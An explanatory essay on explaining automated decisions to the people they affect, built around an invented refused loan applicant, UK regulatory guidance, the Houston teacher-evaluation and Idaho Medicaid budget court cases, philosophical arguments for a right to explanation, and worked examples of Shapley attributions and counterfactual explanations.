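# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect

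## What is being explained, and to whom?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. Explaining such a decision means telling someone how and why it was made, in a form they can use. Computer scientists call their part of this work explainable AI. Philosophers and lawyers work on it too, since the question of what reasons one party owes another long predates computers.

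How common these decisions are depends on what one counts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, uses "automated decision-making" for decisions that significantly affect a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses reported any in 2024. The share was about 10% among large organisations, and public bodies already automate some checks on welfare eligibility and fraud. Including systems that only advise a human would presumably raise these figures considerably. Among UK adults, 91% have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

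### A refused loan

One invented case runs through everything that follows. Ana applies to a lender for a loan. The lender's computer scores every applicant by a fixed rule:

score = 2 × monthly income (in hundreds of euros) + 5 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 50. Ana earns €2,200 a month, has lived at her address for one year and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 44 + 5 − 10 = 39, so the lender refuses her.

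Ana moved because she was fleeing a violent home, but the score has no input for why someone moved. She also never missed a payment, so the missed payment in her file is a mistake.

The example uses a rule with three terms, far simpler than most of what people call AI, so that a reader can check every figure by hand. Such a simple rule is still relevant. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) notes that automated decision-making need not involve complex algorithms or AI. A credit score can also come from machine learning, where a program derives its own rule from past cases, and nobody may be able to work out that score by hand.

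Much of what computers produce, such as a meeting summary, rarely changes anyone's life and so needs no explanation of this kind. A decision has ethical consequences when it affects someone's livelihood, liberty, health or standing, or when it divides benefits and burdens among people. The lender's decision to refuse Ana credit does both, because it keeps her from money she may need and is one of many decisions that divide credit among applicants.

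Regulators make a similar distinction for legal purposes. The ICO worked on the question with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The consultation draft of their *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019) defines a significant effect as one on a person's legal status or rights, or one with an equivalent impact on their circumstances, behaviour or opportunities. Its examples are welfare and loan decisions. The ICO has since added a hospital that sorts incoming patients by urgency, and an insurer that sets premiums by inferring from social media posts how safely people drive.

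The same kind of decision can also affect one person more than another. The ICO notes that people in precarious finances may be less able to understand or challenge a decision and may suffer more if it is wrong. Ana could easily be one of these people.

### Three things to explain

When Ana asks why the lender refused her, she may be asking about her own case, about how the scoring system works in general, or about the people who set it up. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another.

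She scored 39 points, and the lender requires 50. Her income, her one year at the address and the missed payment on file determined the score.

The system's general behaviour is what the rule does across all applicants. For example, it counts a year at one address for as much as €250 of monthly income. General behaviour also includes things the formula doesn't show, such as how many accepted applicants fail to repay, or whether the lender refuses women more often than men.

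The decision also depended on human choices. Somebody at the lender, or at a firm that sold it the score, picked these three inputs, their weights and the cut-off. Somebody also decided that the reason for a move would not count, and that the lender would trust entries about missed payments without asking the applicant.

With Ana's rule, anyone who knows the formula can account for any single score. With machine learning, an engineer may be able to show that a model predicts repayment well on average without knowing why it gave one applicant a low score. Good average performance is also weak evidence about individuals. The ICO warns that a pattern which holds for a large part of the population may not hold for a given person, so organisations can end up judging people by group characteristics that do not fit their circumstances. For example, borrowers who have moved recently may default more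 often, but Ana's recent move has nothing to do with whether she will repay.

*What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of the final guidance that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, uses a coarser division. "Outcome-based" explanations clarify the result of a particular decision, while "process-based" explanations show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. This scheme has no separate category for the system's general behaviour, and accuracy figures appear in both categories. This is a weakness because a lender could keep exemplary records of its design process and still use a rule that treats some group badly, and an applicant who saw only those records and her own score would not find out.

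### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

Explaining a decision means describing how and why it came about, while justifying it means arguing that it was right, or at least permissible, by some norm, such as a law, a standard of fairness or the lender's own policy. A lender can easily do one without the other. The arithmetic completely explains why Ana was refused, but it doesn't show that a lender should give fewer points to people who have recently moved. The lender might defend that rule by showing that it predicts defaults better than loan officers used to, but Ana still wouldn't learn why she was refused.

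The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* distinguishes interpretability from justifiability. Interpretability is the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context. Justifiability means showing that both the outcome and the processes behind it are sustainable, safe, fair and driven by responsibly managed data. The ICO combines the two, saying that the "primary aim" of explaining a decision is "justifying a particular result" to the individual concerned.

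This is partly right, because Ana wants to know whether the lender had good reason to refuse her, not the sum for its own sake. But an organisation that sets out to justify a result has a motive to select the facts that support it, and the fact that would help Ana most, the mistaken entry, undermines it. The ICO also says that explanation has a different purpose, to let people judge whether the reasoning was flawed and argue against it if so. That purpose requires an account of what happened, even if it makes the lender look bad.

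It also requires the account to be faithful, meaning that the factors in it are the ones that produced the decision. Suppose the lender wrote to Ana that her employment history was too short. The letter might sound sensible, and she might believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the rule has no input for employment.

A faithful explanation accurately describes how a decision was made, even if the decision relied on something false. If the letter cites one missed payment, it is faithful because that entry lowered Ana's score by ten points, even though she missed no payment. This makes the letter useful to her, because she can spot the error only if the lender reports the false entry it relied on. Ana did flee a violent home, and that is important, but a faithful explanation of the score cannot list it as a factor because it played no part in the score.

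A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, rather than from the decision process itself. Anyone with Ana's file and the formula can read her explanation directly from them. A machine-learned model may contain millions of numbers that people can't interpret, so developers run a second program that, for example, varies the inputs and measures how the output changes to estimate which inputs mattered. The refusal letters would also be post hoc if a language model drafted them from the applicant's file and the result.

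Post hoc explanations can be faithful, but the methods that produce them don't guarantee it, so somebody has to check. The ICO asks organisations to consider roughly this question: whether their "supplementary explanation tools" are good enough to give meaningful and accurate information about a complex system's logic.

### Who asks, and what for

Ana is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions and is accountable for them. It helps to establish these roles early. When a human decides alone, it is clear whom to ask for the reasons, but the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute observed in their draft that involving an AI system can make this less clear. Ana, the lender's staff and several others are stakeholders, meaning they have a legitimate interest in the decision.

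Ana wants to understand the refusal and to challenge it if it is wrong. She needs to see, in ordinary words, what the lender had on file about her and how each item affected her score. She also needs someone to write to.

Some lenders have a caseworker look at a score before it becomes a decision. To decide whether to rely on the score of 39, it helps the caseworker to know how often the score is wrong, for what sort of applicant, and what it leaves out. Caseworkers also give explanations. Where a human has a meaningful part in the decision, the ICO expects the organisation to tell the person affected how and why the human reached that judgement with the system's help.

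A developer looks for faults, such as an input that the program misreads or a rule that no longer fits the people who apply. Developers can use technical detail that would overwhelm Ana. A regulator checks whether decisions are legal and will want records, results for different groups and the names of those responsible. A third party, such as another applicant with Ana's income, may want to see that the lender treats similar cases alike, which an explanation of Ana's case alone cannot show.

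A single document cannot serve all of these people, and the risk is that those with the least power get the worst one. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) distinguish decision makers, such as a doctor who works with a diagnostic system, from decision subjects and legal representatives. They argue that companies have incentives to build explanations that decision makers can act on, but no comparable incentive to do so for patients or tenants. Explanations given to decision subjects may therefore leave out information that would help them at the decision maker's expense. This short workshop paper draws on a case study of medical AI and earlier literature, and does not measure how often such omissions occur. The incentive it describes is plausible in lending, where a refused applicant who finds an error takes up the lender's time.

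Their inclusion of lawyers is also useful because it shows that people can have plenty of information about a system but very little explanation of it. Mansi and colleagues cite a study of public defenders who had to scrutinise forensic software. The defenders had access to performance evaluations but still struggled to build a case, partly because they found it hard to understand how people develop and use such software.

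### Six types of explanation

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, has a chapter on what goes into an explanation and sorts the possible contents into six types. The government asked for the guidance in 2018, and the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice and "not a statutory code". The ICO's *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* reports positive feedback from a consultation with 56 organisations that use AI to make decisions about their customers. These organisations deploy AI, so the feedback does not come from people in Ana's position.

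The guidance is also due to be overtaken. The regulator put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. A later notice on the guidance mentions only that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Since 12 May 2026 the regulator has had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, but it is not likely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in November. Meanwhile a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records. For now, then, the six types are official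 advice. They are still a handy inventory, and each has something to offer in Ana's case:

- Rationale, the reasons for the decision in plain language. The lender tells Ana that her income, her single year at the address and a missed payment on file left her 11 points short.
- Responsibility, who develops and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review. The lender tells Ana which team reviews refusals, how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider.
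- Data, what information went into the decision and where it came from. Ana learns who supplied the entry about the missed payment.
- Fairness, what the deployer did to avoid bias and whether it treated this person equitably. The lender can show that a man with Ana's figures would also score 39, which leaves open whether the points for long residence work against women who flee violence.
- Safety and performance, how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is. The lender tells Ana how often its score misjudges applicants, though it cannot promise that it judged her correctly.
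- Impact, what the decision may do to the person and to society. Before Ana applies, the lender tells her what would follow from a refusal, for instance whether other lenders would see it.

By the definitions above, only the rationale and data types are mainly explanations of why Ana was refused. Most of what comes under fairness, safety and performance is evidence that the deployer behaved well, so it is justification. The data explanation may be more useful to Ana than the rationale. She can learn from the rationale that a missed payment counted against her, but she needs to know the source of the entry to get it corrected. A full list of the inputs would also let her notice that the reason for her move is missing. The ICO counts both wrong data and the failure to take relevant data into account as grounds for a challenge.

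All six types, however, consist of things the lender tells Ana, and none covers her telling the lender that the entry is false and that she moved to escape violence. The responsibility explanation comes closest, because it identifies someone she could tell.

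## Why does a decision with ethical consequences call for an explanation?

The six types cover what a lender could tell Ana, but not whether it owes her an explanation. Two American courts have considered what public bodies owed people who lost jobs or care because of a number they could not check.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district judged its teachers partly by EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the average progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average for the same grade or course. It divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance, and uses the ratio to place the teacher in one of five bands. The district called teachers with a ratio of −2 or lower ineffective. In 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, and over three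 school years it removed between 20% and 25% of them each year.

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, as Education Week (2017) reported. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas gives the fullest account of what teachers knew. The district gave them an overview of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the pupils linked to them, but not the formulas, the code or most of the test scores behind the result. The district didn't have the formulas or the code either, because SAS treated them as trade secrets, and the district never checked the figures that SAS sent. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce their scores.

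No teacher proved that a particular score was wrong, but their complaint was that they had no way to prove it. The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, points to Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher whom the district rated ineffective based on EVAAS. His award doesn't show that SAS miscalculated his score, but neither he nor the district could find out whether it had.

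The teachers' main claim concerned due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes someone's life, liberty or property. A job under an unexpired contract counts as property. Earlier rulings required that a teacher facing dismissal learn the cause in enough detail "to show any error that may exist". The judge found that Houston's teachers had no way to show errors in their scores, and he refused to dismiss the claim. He held that the district could not use secret scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs, even though SAS was entitled to keep its secrets.

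The teachers lost their other claims, including that EVAAS was a poor measure of teaching. The judge replied that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". In the terms used above, the ruling gave teachers a strong claim to an explanation that let them check their scores, but almost no claim to a justification of the scores as a measure of teaching.

The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled before trial. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using EVAAS.

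### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The money comes through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor visits each person and fills in a form about their needs, and software turns the answers into a budget that limits how much care the person can have.

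The software begins with a fixed amount and adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. For K.C., one of the people who sued, the starting amount for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other answers.

In July 2011 the state changed the amounts, and many budgets fell. The original complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged cuts of up to 42%. The letters stated the new budget without explaining why it was lower, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research site. Yet the calculation was a sum, like Ana's score, and a clerk with the list of amounts could have explained it by hand. A decision can therefore be opaque without any machine learning. Houston's teachers faced a complicated program and a vendor's trade secrets, whereas Idaho just didn't disclose its arithmetic.

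The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built its tool, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes the process in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). Officials started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. The remaining records included a person with a supposed budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little for their needs, which meant hundreds of people. Staff at one time reconsidered budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with bad budgets were presumably more likely to ask, so this isn't the error rate for everybody, but it shows how much a person could gain by objecting.

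The state had abolished that process by 2016. It still allowed appeals, but at the first stage a manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no written rule defined. People whose appeals failed at this stage did not learn why. They could look at the assessor's scoring booklet but could not use it as evidence at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright. If the assessor had added up the scores wrongly, they could not show the hearing officer the mistake.

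The state proposed better letters, and Judge Lynn Winmill kept rejecting them. One version listed factors that might have affected a budget, but he objected that it failed to explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him in 2015 about an earlier letter. It held that the Medicaid Act requires a notice to give the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

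In 2016 Winmill went further, ruling that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would test and improve the tool, define "health and safety", let recipients challenge the booklet, and find each person a competent helper for an appeal. The parties settled that year. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the organisation that represented the recipients, reports that the state has still not introduced a fair new system, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

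Due process binds only public bodies, so neither ruling would help Ana against a private lender. Complaints against companies, such as those brought in Europe by Uber drivers and by a customer scored by Dun & Bradstreet, rest on data protection law. Whether a lender owes Ana an explanation where no law requires one is a moral question. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that the literature on explainable AI has paid much less attention to this question than to what explanations are and how to program them.

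### Finding mistakes and doing better next time

The most practical argument for explaining decisions is that explanations improve them. An explanation may let the person affected point out a mistake, as Ana could with the missed payment. If the decision was correct, the same information may help her qualify next time.

If the lender deletes the false entry, Ana's score rises to 49. The lender would still refuse her, but she would need only €50 more a month to reach a score of 50.

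If the aim is fewer wrong decisions, however, a more accurate system might achieve it better than an explained one. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that in medicine, proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and few patients would have been better off waiting to find out. The British Psychological Society reports a similar argument from a team of researchers who think it may harm social welfare to demand more transparency from an accurate algorithm than from the less accurate people it would replace.

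The Society comments that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier, and somebody has to provide evidence for it. Houston and Idaho had very little such evidence. Houston did not check SAS's figures, and Idaho knew it needed to recalculate its tool every year but didn't.

Medicine is also a favourable case for London's argument, because a doctor usually wants the same thing as the patient, can often see whether a treatment worked, and needs consent to give it. Ana's lender has interests of its own and never finds out which of the people it refuses would have repaid.

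Even good evidence that a system is accurate overall doesn't show which of its decisions are wrong. If the lender refuses 1,000 people and is right about 950 of them, that record doesn't help anyone find the other 50. Explanations might help identify some of them, at least those with a false entry on file. Winmill made much the same point when he wrote that "averages do not negate specifics", in response to Idaho's argument that the average recipient spent less than the budget allowed.

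Accuracy and explanation are usually compatible, and they conflict only when the most accurate model is one that nobody can explain. Someone who values explanations only for the errors they prevent then has to compare those errors with the ones a less accurate model would add, and sometimes the unexplained model will make fewer errors overall. London seems to be right about a well-tested program that reads scans for a consenting patient.

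This argument covers decisions that rest on facts the person can correct or change. It gives little support to explaining a correct decision that depends on, say, someone's age. It also justifies an explanation only when the benefits exceed the costs, so a lender could stop providing one if the costs were higher.

### Advocating for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, defends something firmer. She understands a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, justified because it protects an important interest better than the alternatives would and at a tolerable cost. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

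1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
2. Some institutions are hierarchical, have serious effects on people's lives and are practically impossible to avoid. These are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can advocate for themselves.
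3. Opacity prevents this, whether it comes from an algorithm or from an ordinary bureaucracy.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The practical argument mostly left out influence over the rules. Even with her file corrected, Ana scores 49, partly because the lender gives few points to anyone who has just moved, whatever the reason. No false entry causes this, so her objection is to the rule itself, and to make it she must know what the rule is and why the lender adopted it. For this purpose Vredenburgh asks for a "normative" explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. To plan ahead, people need causal information, such as what tends to make borrowers repay.

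Critics will doubt the fourth premise, because audits and appeals might protect people without individual explanations. An auditor with access to every file could discover that a lender refuses too many women, which no individual applicant could see from her own refusal letter. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

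Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father, and they might learn of the same result without realising that it could be evidence of discrimination, because nobody had told them why the employer thought the test relevant.

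She adds that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. For example, recipients in Idaho could appeal all along but had to guess what to argue. An audit would not have been enough for Ana either, because a false entry in one file produces no pattern for an audit to detect. But audits do find problems that individuals miss, and Winmill ordered both testing and reasons.

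The Idaho case also shows that an explanation alone achieves little. Almost 39% of recipients had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the letter. Vredenburgh accepts this, and the right to explanation she defends includes free help from experts and advocates.

She concedes more on cost. She thinks tailored explanations for everyone would be too expensive, so in general decision-makers owe a high-level account of their rules. Her example is an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly accused seasonal workers of earning too much in months when they had no work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without explanations of their individual cases.

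This worked because the mistake was in the method. The mistake in Ana's case is in her file, and no description of the formula, however clear, would reveal it. Houston's teachers also had a general description, and the court found that it did not let them check anything. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where the stakes justify them, such as for loan applications in unequal societies. But her premises seem to require more, because people can't contest a decision that depends on their record without seeing that record.

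The argument covers decisions about welfare, criminal justice and credit, and at least some decisions about employment, whether private firms or the state make them. It leaves out low-stakes decisions and institutions that people can easily avoid.

### Reasons that other people could accept

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, starts from the power of the decision-maker. Every system for deciding about people contains assumptions that someone could dispute. Ana's lender assumes that a correlation between moving house and missing payments is enough to act on, and that it is fair to judge Ana by how other people behaved after they moved. Reasonable people disagree about both. If the lender can act on its own view without having to justify it, Ana is subject to the lender's opinions.

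Giving reasons would be an empty formality if the lender's standards always prevailed, but any applicant could veto a careful and accurate system if Ana's always did. Binns's solution draws on the political idea of public reason, developed by John Rawls and others, which holds that common rules need a justification that all reasonable people could accept despite their different beliefs. A lender would have to defend its system in those terms. If it could say only that a neural network had produced the answer, Binns thinks we might conclude that it had failed to justify the decision.

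The standard also applies to applicants. If landlords used to favour an applicant because of his religion, he could not object when a new system ended the favouritism, because he could not expect others to accept his reason.

One difficulty is that democratic laws already limit what lenders may do, and those laws have presumably passed some test of public acceptability. Binns answers that legislators can't foresee everything a system will do, and that having to account for it makes the deployer spell out its goals and limits. This answer is convincing, but shared principles may not settle the details. Everyone may agree that a lender should treat similar applicants alike and still disagree about how many points an applicant should get for living at one address for a year.

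Public reason leaves a larger gap in Ana's case, because a lender could publish an excellent defence of its scoring system and never tell her how it had applied the system to her. A defender of Binns could rightly reply that she can't judge whether the reasons hold in her case without knowing what happened in it, but that is really Vredenburgh's point about accountability. Public reason mainly supports a duty to justify rules that powerful organisations impose on many people. The duty is strictest for governments and looser for companies, and it doesn't cover private choices such as whom to date. It also has little bearing on clerical errors, which nobody tries to justify.

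### Being owed an answer

Suppose Ana's file is correct, the rule is fair, and nothing she could do would change the result. Many people would still think it wrong for the lender to refuse her without explaining why. The arguments so far don't easily explain this, because she would have nothing to correct, plan or contest.

People can understand reasons and respond to them. Someone who seriously harms or disappoints a person and will not say why ignores this ability and treats her as an object to manage. Treating her as a person therefore includes being ready to give her reasons and to hear what she thinks of them. Philosophers call this readiness answerability.

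American law contains a trace of the idea that explaining a decision shows respect. The Houston opinion quotes the Supreme Court's view that fair procedure exists partly to reduce mistakes and partly to give people "a feeling that the government has dealt with" them fairly. That wording is a little alarming, because a polite but false letter might give them the feeling just as well. Respect requires the true reasons, even if they leave Ana angrier than a false letter would. Whether explanations make people feel better treated is a separate, empirical question.

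Humans can also find it hard to give the true reasons for their decisions. A loan officer who dislikes Ana's accent may sincerely believe that he refused her because of her address. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making has similar transparency problems, and worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their case to two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that such AI should be more transparent.

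The first premise may well be true of what goes on inside someone's head. The second doesn't follow, because if both are bad, we might reasonably ask more of both. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

The Houston teachers did not need a higher standard than courts had already applied in cases without algorithms. The judge relied on a 1970 ruling about the dismissal of teachers and a 1982 ruling about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests that they couldn't repeat because the samples no longer existed. In both cases, the courts asked for a chance to check the evidence, not for access to anyone's thoughts.

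A human loan officer can meet the demand for an explanation by producing the file and the rule, and Ana can then ask him a further question. The comparison with humans is therefore a good reply to anyone who insists on knowing everything that happens inside a model, but it doesn't excuse a lender that can't or won't say which facts and rule it used.

Answerability covers any serious decision about a person, including one that is correct and final. It does little to settle how much detail that person should get, and it doesn't support the claims of regulators or rival applicants, who need information for other reasons. It also requires somebody to answer. The lender has not answered Ana if a program prints the reasons for refusing her a loan but nobody there will read her reply.

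## What must the explanation contain?

Once a lender accepts that it owes Ana an explanation, it still has to decide what to put in it. Computer scientists mostly offer two forms. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. Both can be accurate and still leave out things Ana needs to know.

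### Dividing the score among the inputs

A popular way to calculate attributions comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's gains among players who contributed different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) adapted the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP, with the inputs as the players and the model's output as the gain.

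An employee has to guess Ana's score without seeing her file. The best guess is the average applicant's score. That applicant earns €2,400 a month, has lived at one address for four years and has 0.5 missed payments, which gives 48 + 20 − 5 = 63. The employee then reads the file one item at a time. Ana's income of €2,200 lowers the guess to 59, her single year at the address lowers it to 44, and the missed payment lowers it to 39. The change in the guess at each step is the contribution of that input.

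With most machine-learned models, the size of each step depends on the order in which the employee reads the items. The Shapley value of an input is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders. For input j out of M inputs, the formula is:

φ(j) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

S is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

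The order makes no difference to Ana's contributions, because the lender's rule is a plain sum, as long as the inputs are also independent, meaning that none of them gives a clue about the others. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) includes a proof that the formula then shrinks to:

contribution = weight × (value − average)

| Input | Ana | Average | Weight | Contribution |
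|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (hundreds of euros) | 22 | 24 | 2 | −4 |
| Years at current address | 1 | 4 | 5 | −15 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 |

The contributions add up to −24, which is the difference between the average score of 63 and Ana's 39.

Treating the inputs as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose that applicants who moved a year ago earn €2,200 on average. An employee who reads Ana's address first will lower the guess by 19 points, 15 for the address and 4 for the income it suggests, and reading her actual income will not change the guess further. An employee who reads her income first will attribute some of those points to income. The points each input gets therefore depend on how the developer handles the link between them. Exact calculation is also slow, because it covers every possible group of inputs. Three inputs form 8 groups, but thirty form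 more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values. Whether the estimates are faithful to a complicated model is a separate problem.

Ana can see from the table that, compared with the average applicant, she lost three times as many points for her recent move as for the missed payment. If she thinks a lender should consider why someone moved, she now knows how much that could affect her score.

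The table could easily mislead her about the missed payment, though. She might reasonably conclude from the −5 that she would gain five points if the lender deleted the false entry, but she would gain ten. The table compares her with an average applicant, who has half a missed payment, and deleting the entry would leave her with none. The table also doesn't show her how close she came to approval. She was 24 points below the average but only 11 below the pass mark.

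A different comparison can even change the main reason for the refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official commentary on US credit rules suggests for choosing which reasons to give an applicant. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, as in the table. The other compares them with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark.

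Suppose those borderline applicants, on average, earn €2,100, have lived at their address for two years and have 0.2 missed payments. That gives them 42 + 10 − 2 = 50 points. Compared with them, Ana gains 2 points for income but loses 5 for her address and 8 for the missed payment. The missed payment is now the main reason, even though her file and the rule haven't changed.

The comparison with borderline applicants seems more useful to Ana, because its figures add up to the 11 points she lacked. But both comparisons are legitimate, and she would need to know which one the lender used in order to understand the result. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either. They also point out that a US lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short.

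Developers can also average the size of each input's contributions over all applicants to see which inputs affect the model's output most overall. A regulator might want this information, but it would be little use to Ana, since an input that hardly matters for most people may have determined the outcome of her case.

### What would have had to be different

In a counterfactual explanation, the lender tells the applicant what would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They propose such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned this kind of information as one way to explain an automated decision.

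This kind of explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand how the model works, which is an advantage because even the small neural network in one experiment has 941 weights.

To find a counterfactual automatically, a program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired result. Wachter and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

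In Ana's case, x is her real file, x′ is an altered file, f is the scoring rule and y′ is the target score of 50. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d penalizes distance from the real file. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the altered file scores close enough to 50.

Correcting the file would still leave Ana one point short, but any of these changes would have got her the loan:

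- an income of €2,750 a month
- 3.2 years at her address
- no missed payment and an income of €2,250 a month
- no missed payment and 1.2 years at her address

There are many more, such as €2,500 a month and two years at the address, because the rule requires only a total of 50 and three inputs can contribute to it. All of these statements are true, but they would lead Ana to do very different things. After the first, she would look for another €550 a month. After the last, she would get her file corrected and apply again in about two and a half months.

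### Choosing among true answers

The program is supposed to pick the closest alternative, but there is no natural way to compare a change in euros with a change in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between applicants' values and the median value. A change then counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much. They also favour adding up the changes without squaring them, since this tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs.

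The advice Ana gets would depend on how much other applicants' incomes vary. Suppose the MAD is €600 for income and two years for time at an address. Earning €550 more is then a change of 0.92 and staying 2.2 years longer is a change of 1.1, so the lender's program would select the income change, which is smaller. If another lender used the same rule but its applicants' incomes had a MAD of €400, the income change would be 1.38, and Ana would hear about her address instead.

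The formula also fails on missed payments, the input that matters most to Ana, if more than half of applicants have none, which an average of 0.5 allows. The MAD for missed payments is then zero, and the program has to divide by it. A developer has to substitute another number, and that number determines whether Ana hears about the false entry.

Wachter and colleagues encountered the problem of scale with a network they trained to predict students' first-year law grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the same network yielded two different answers depending on how they measured distance. A simple measure gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. A measure adjusted for how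 widely each figure varies gave 2.9 and 34.1.

Better statistics can rule out an average of 8.4, but they can't determine which true answer Ana should get, because that depends on what the answer is for. That choice is ethical, and at present the lender makes it. If the lender tells Ana only to earn €2,750, it has told her the truth, but she may never find out about the false entry. Mansi and colleagues warn that explanations for decision subjects can become "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender can choose which loan to explain. It might tell someone how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a cheaper one exists or what it requires.

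Even a lender with good intentions would struggle to choose well. Telling Ana to stay at her address for another 2.2 years is dangerous advice if the person she fled finds out where she lives. The lender could avoid this mistake only if it knew why she had moved, which she may not want to reveal. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. To help people run their own lives, the decision-maker has to either guess what is good for them or pry into their affairs.

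A single action can change more than one input. Ana might find a job that pays €2,750 in another town and move there. Her score would then be 55 + 0 − 10 = 45, and the lender would refuse her again because moving had lowered her score, which nobody had told her would happen. If she stayed where she was for a year, she would need to earn only €2,500. Whether a suggested change is realistic is a question of recourse, but even someone who only wants to understand the decision needs to know which other inputs had to stay the same.

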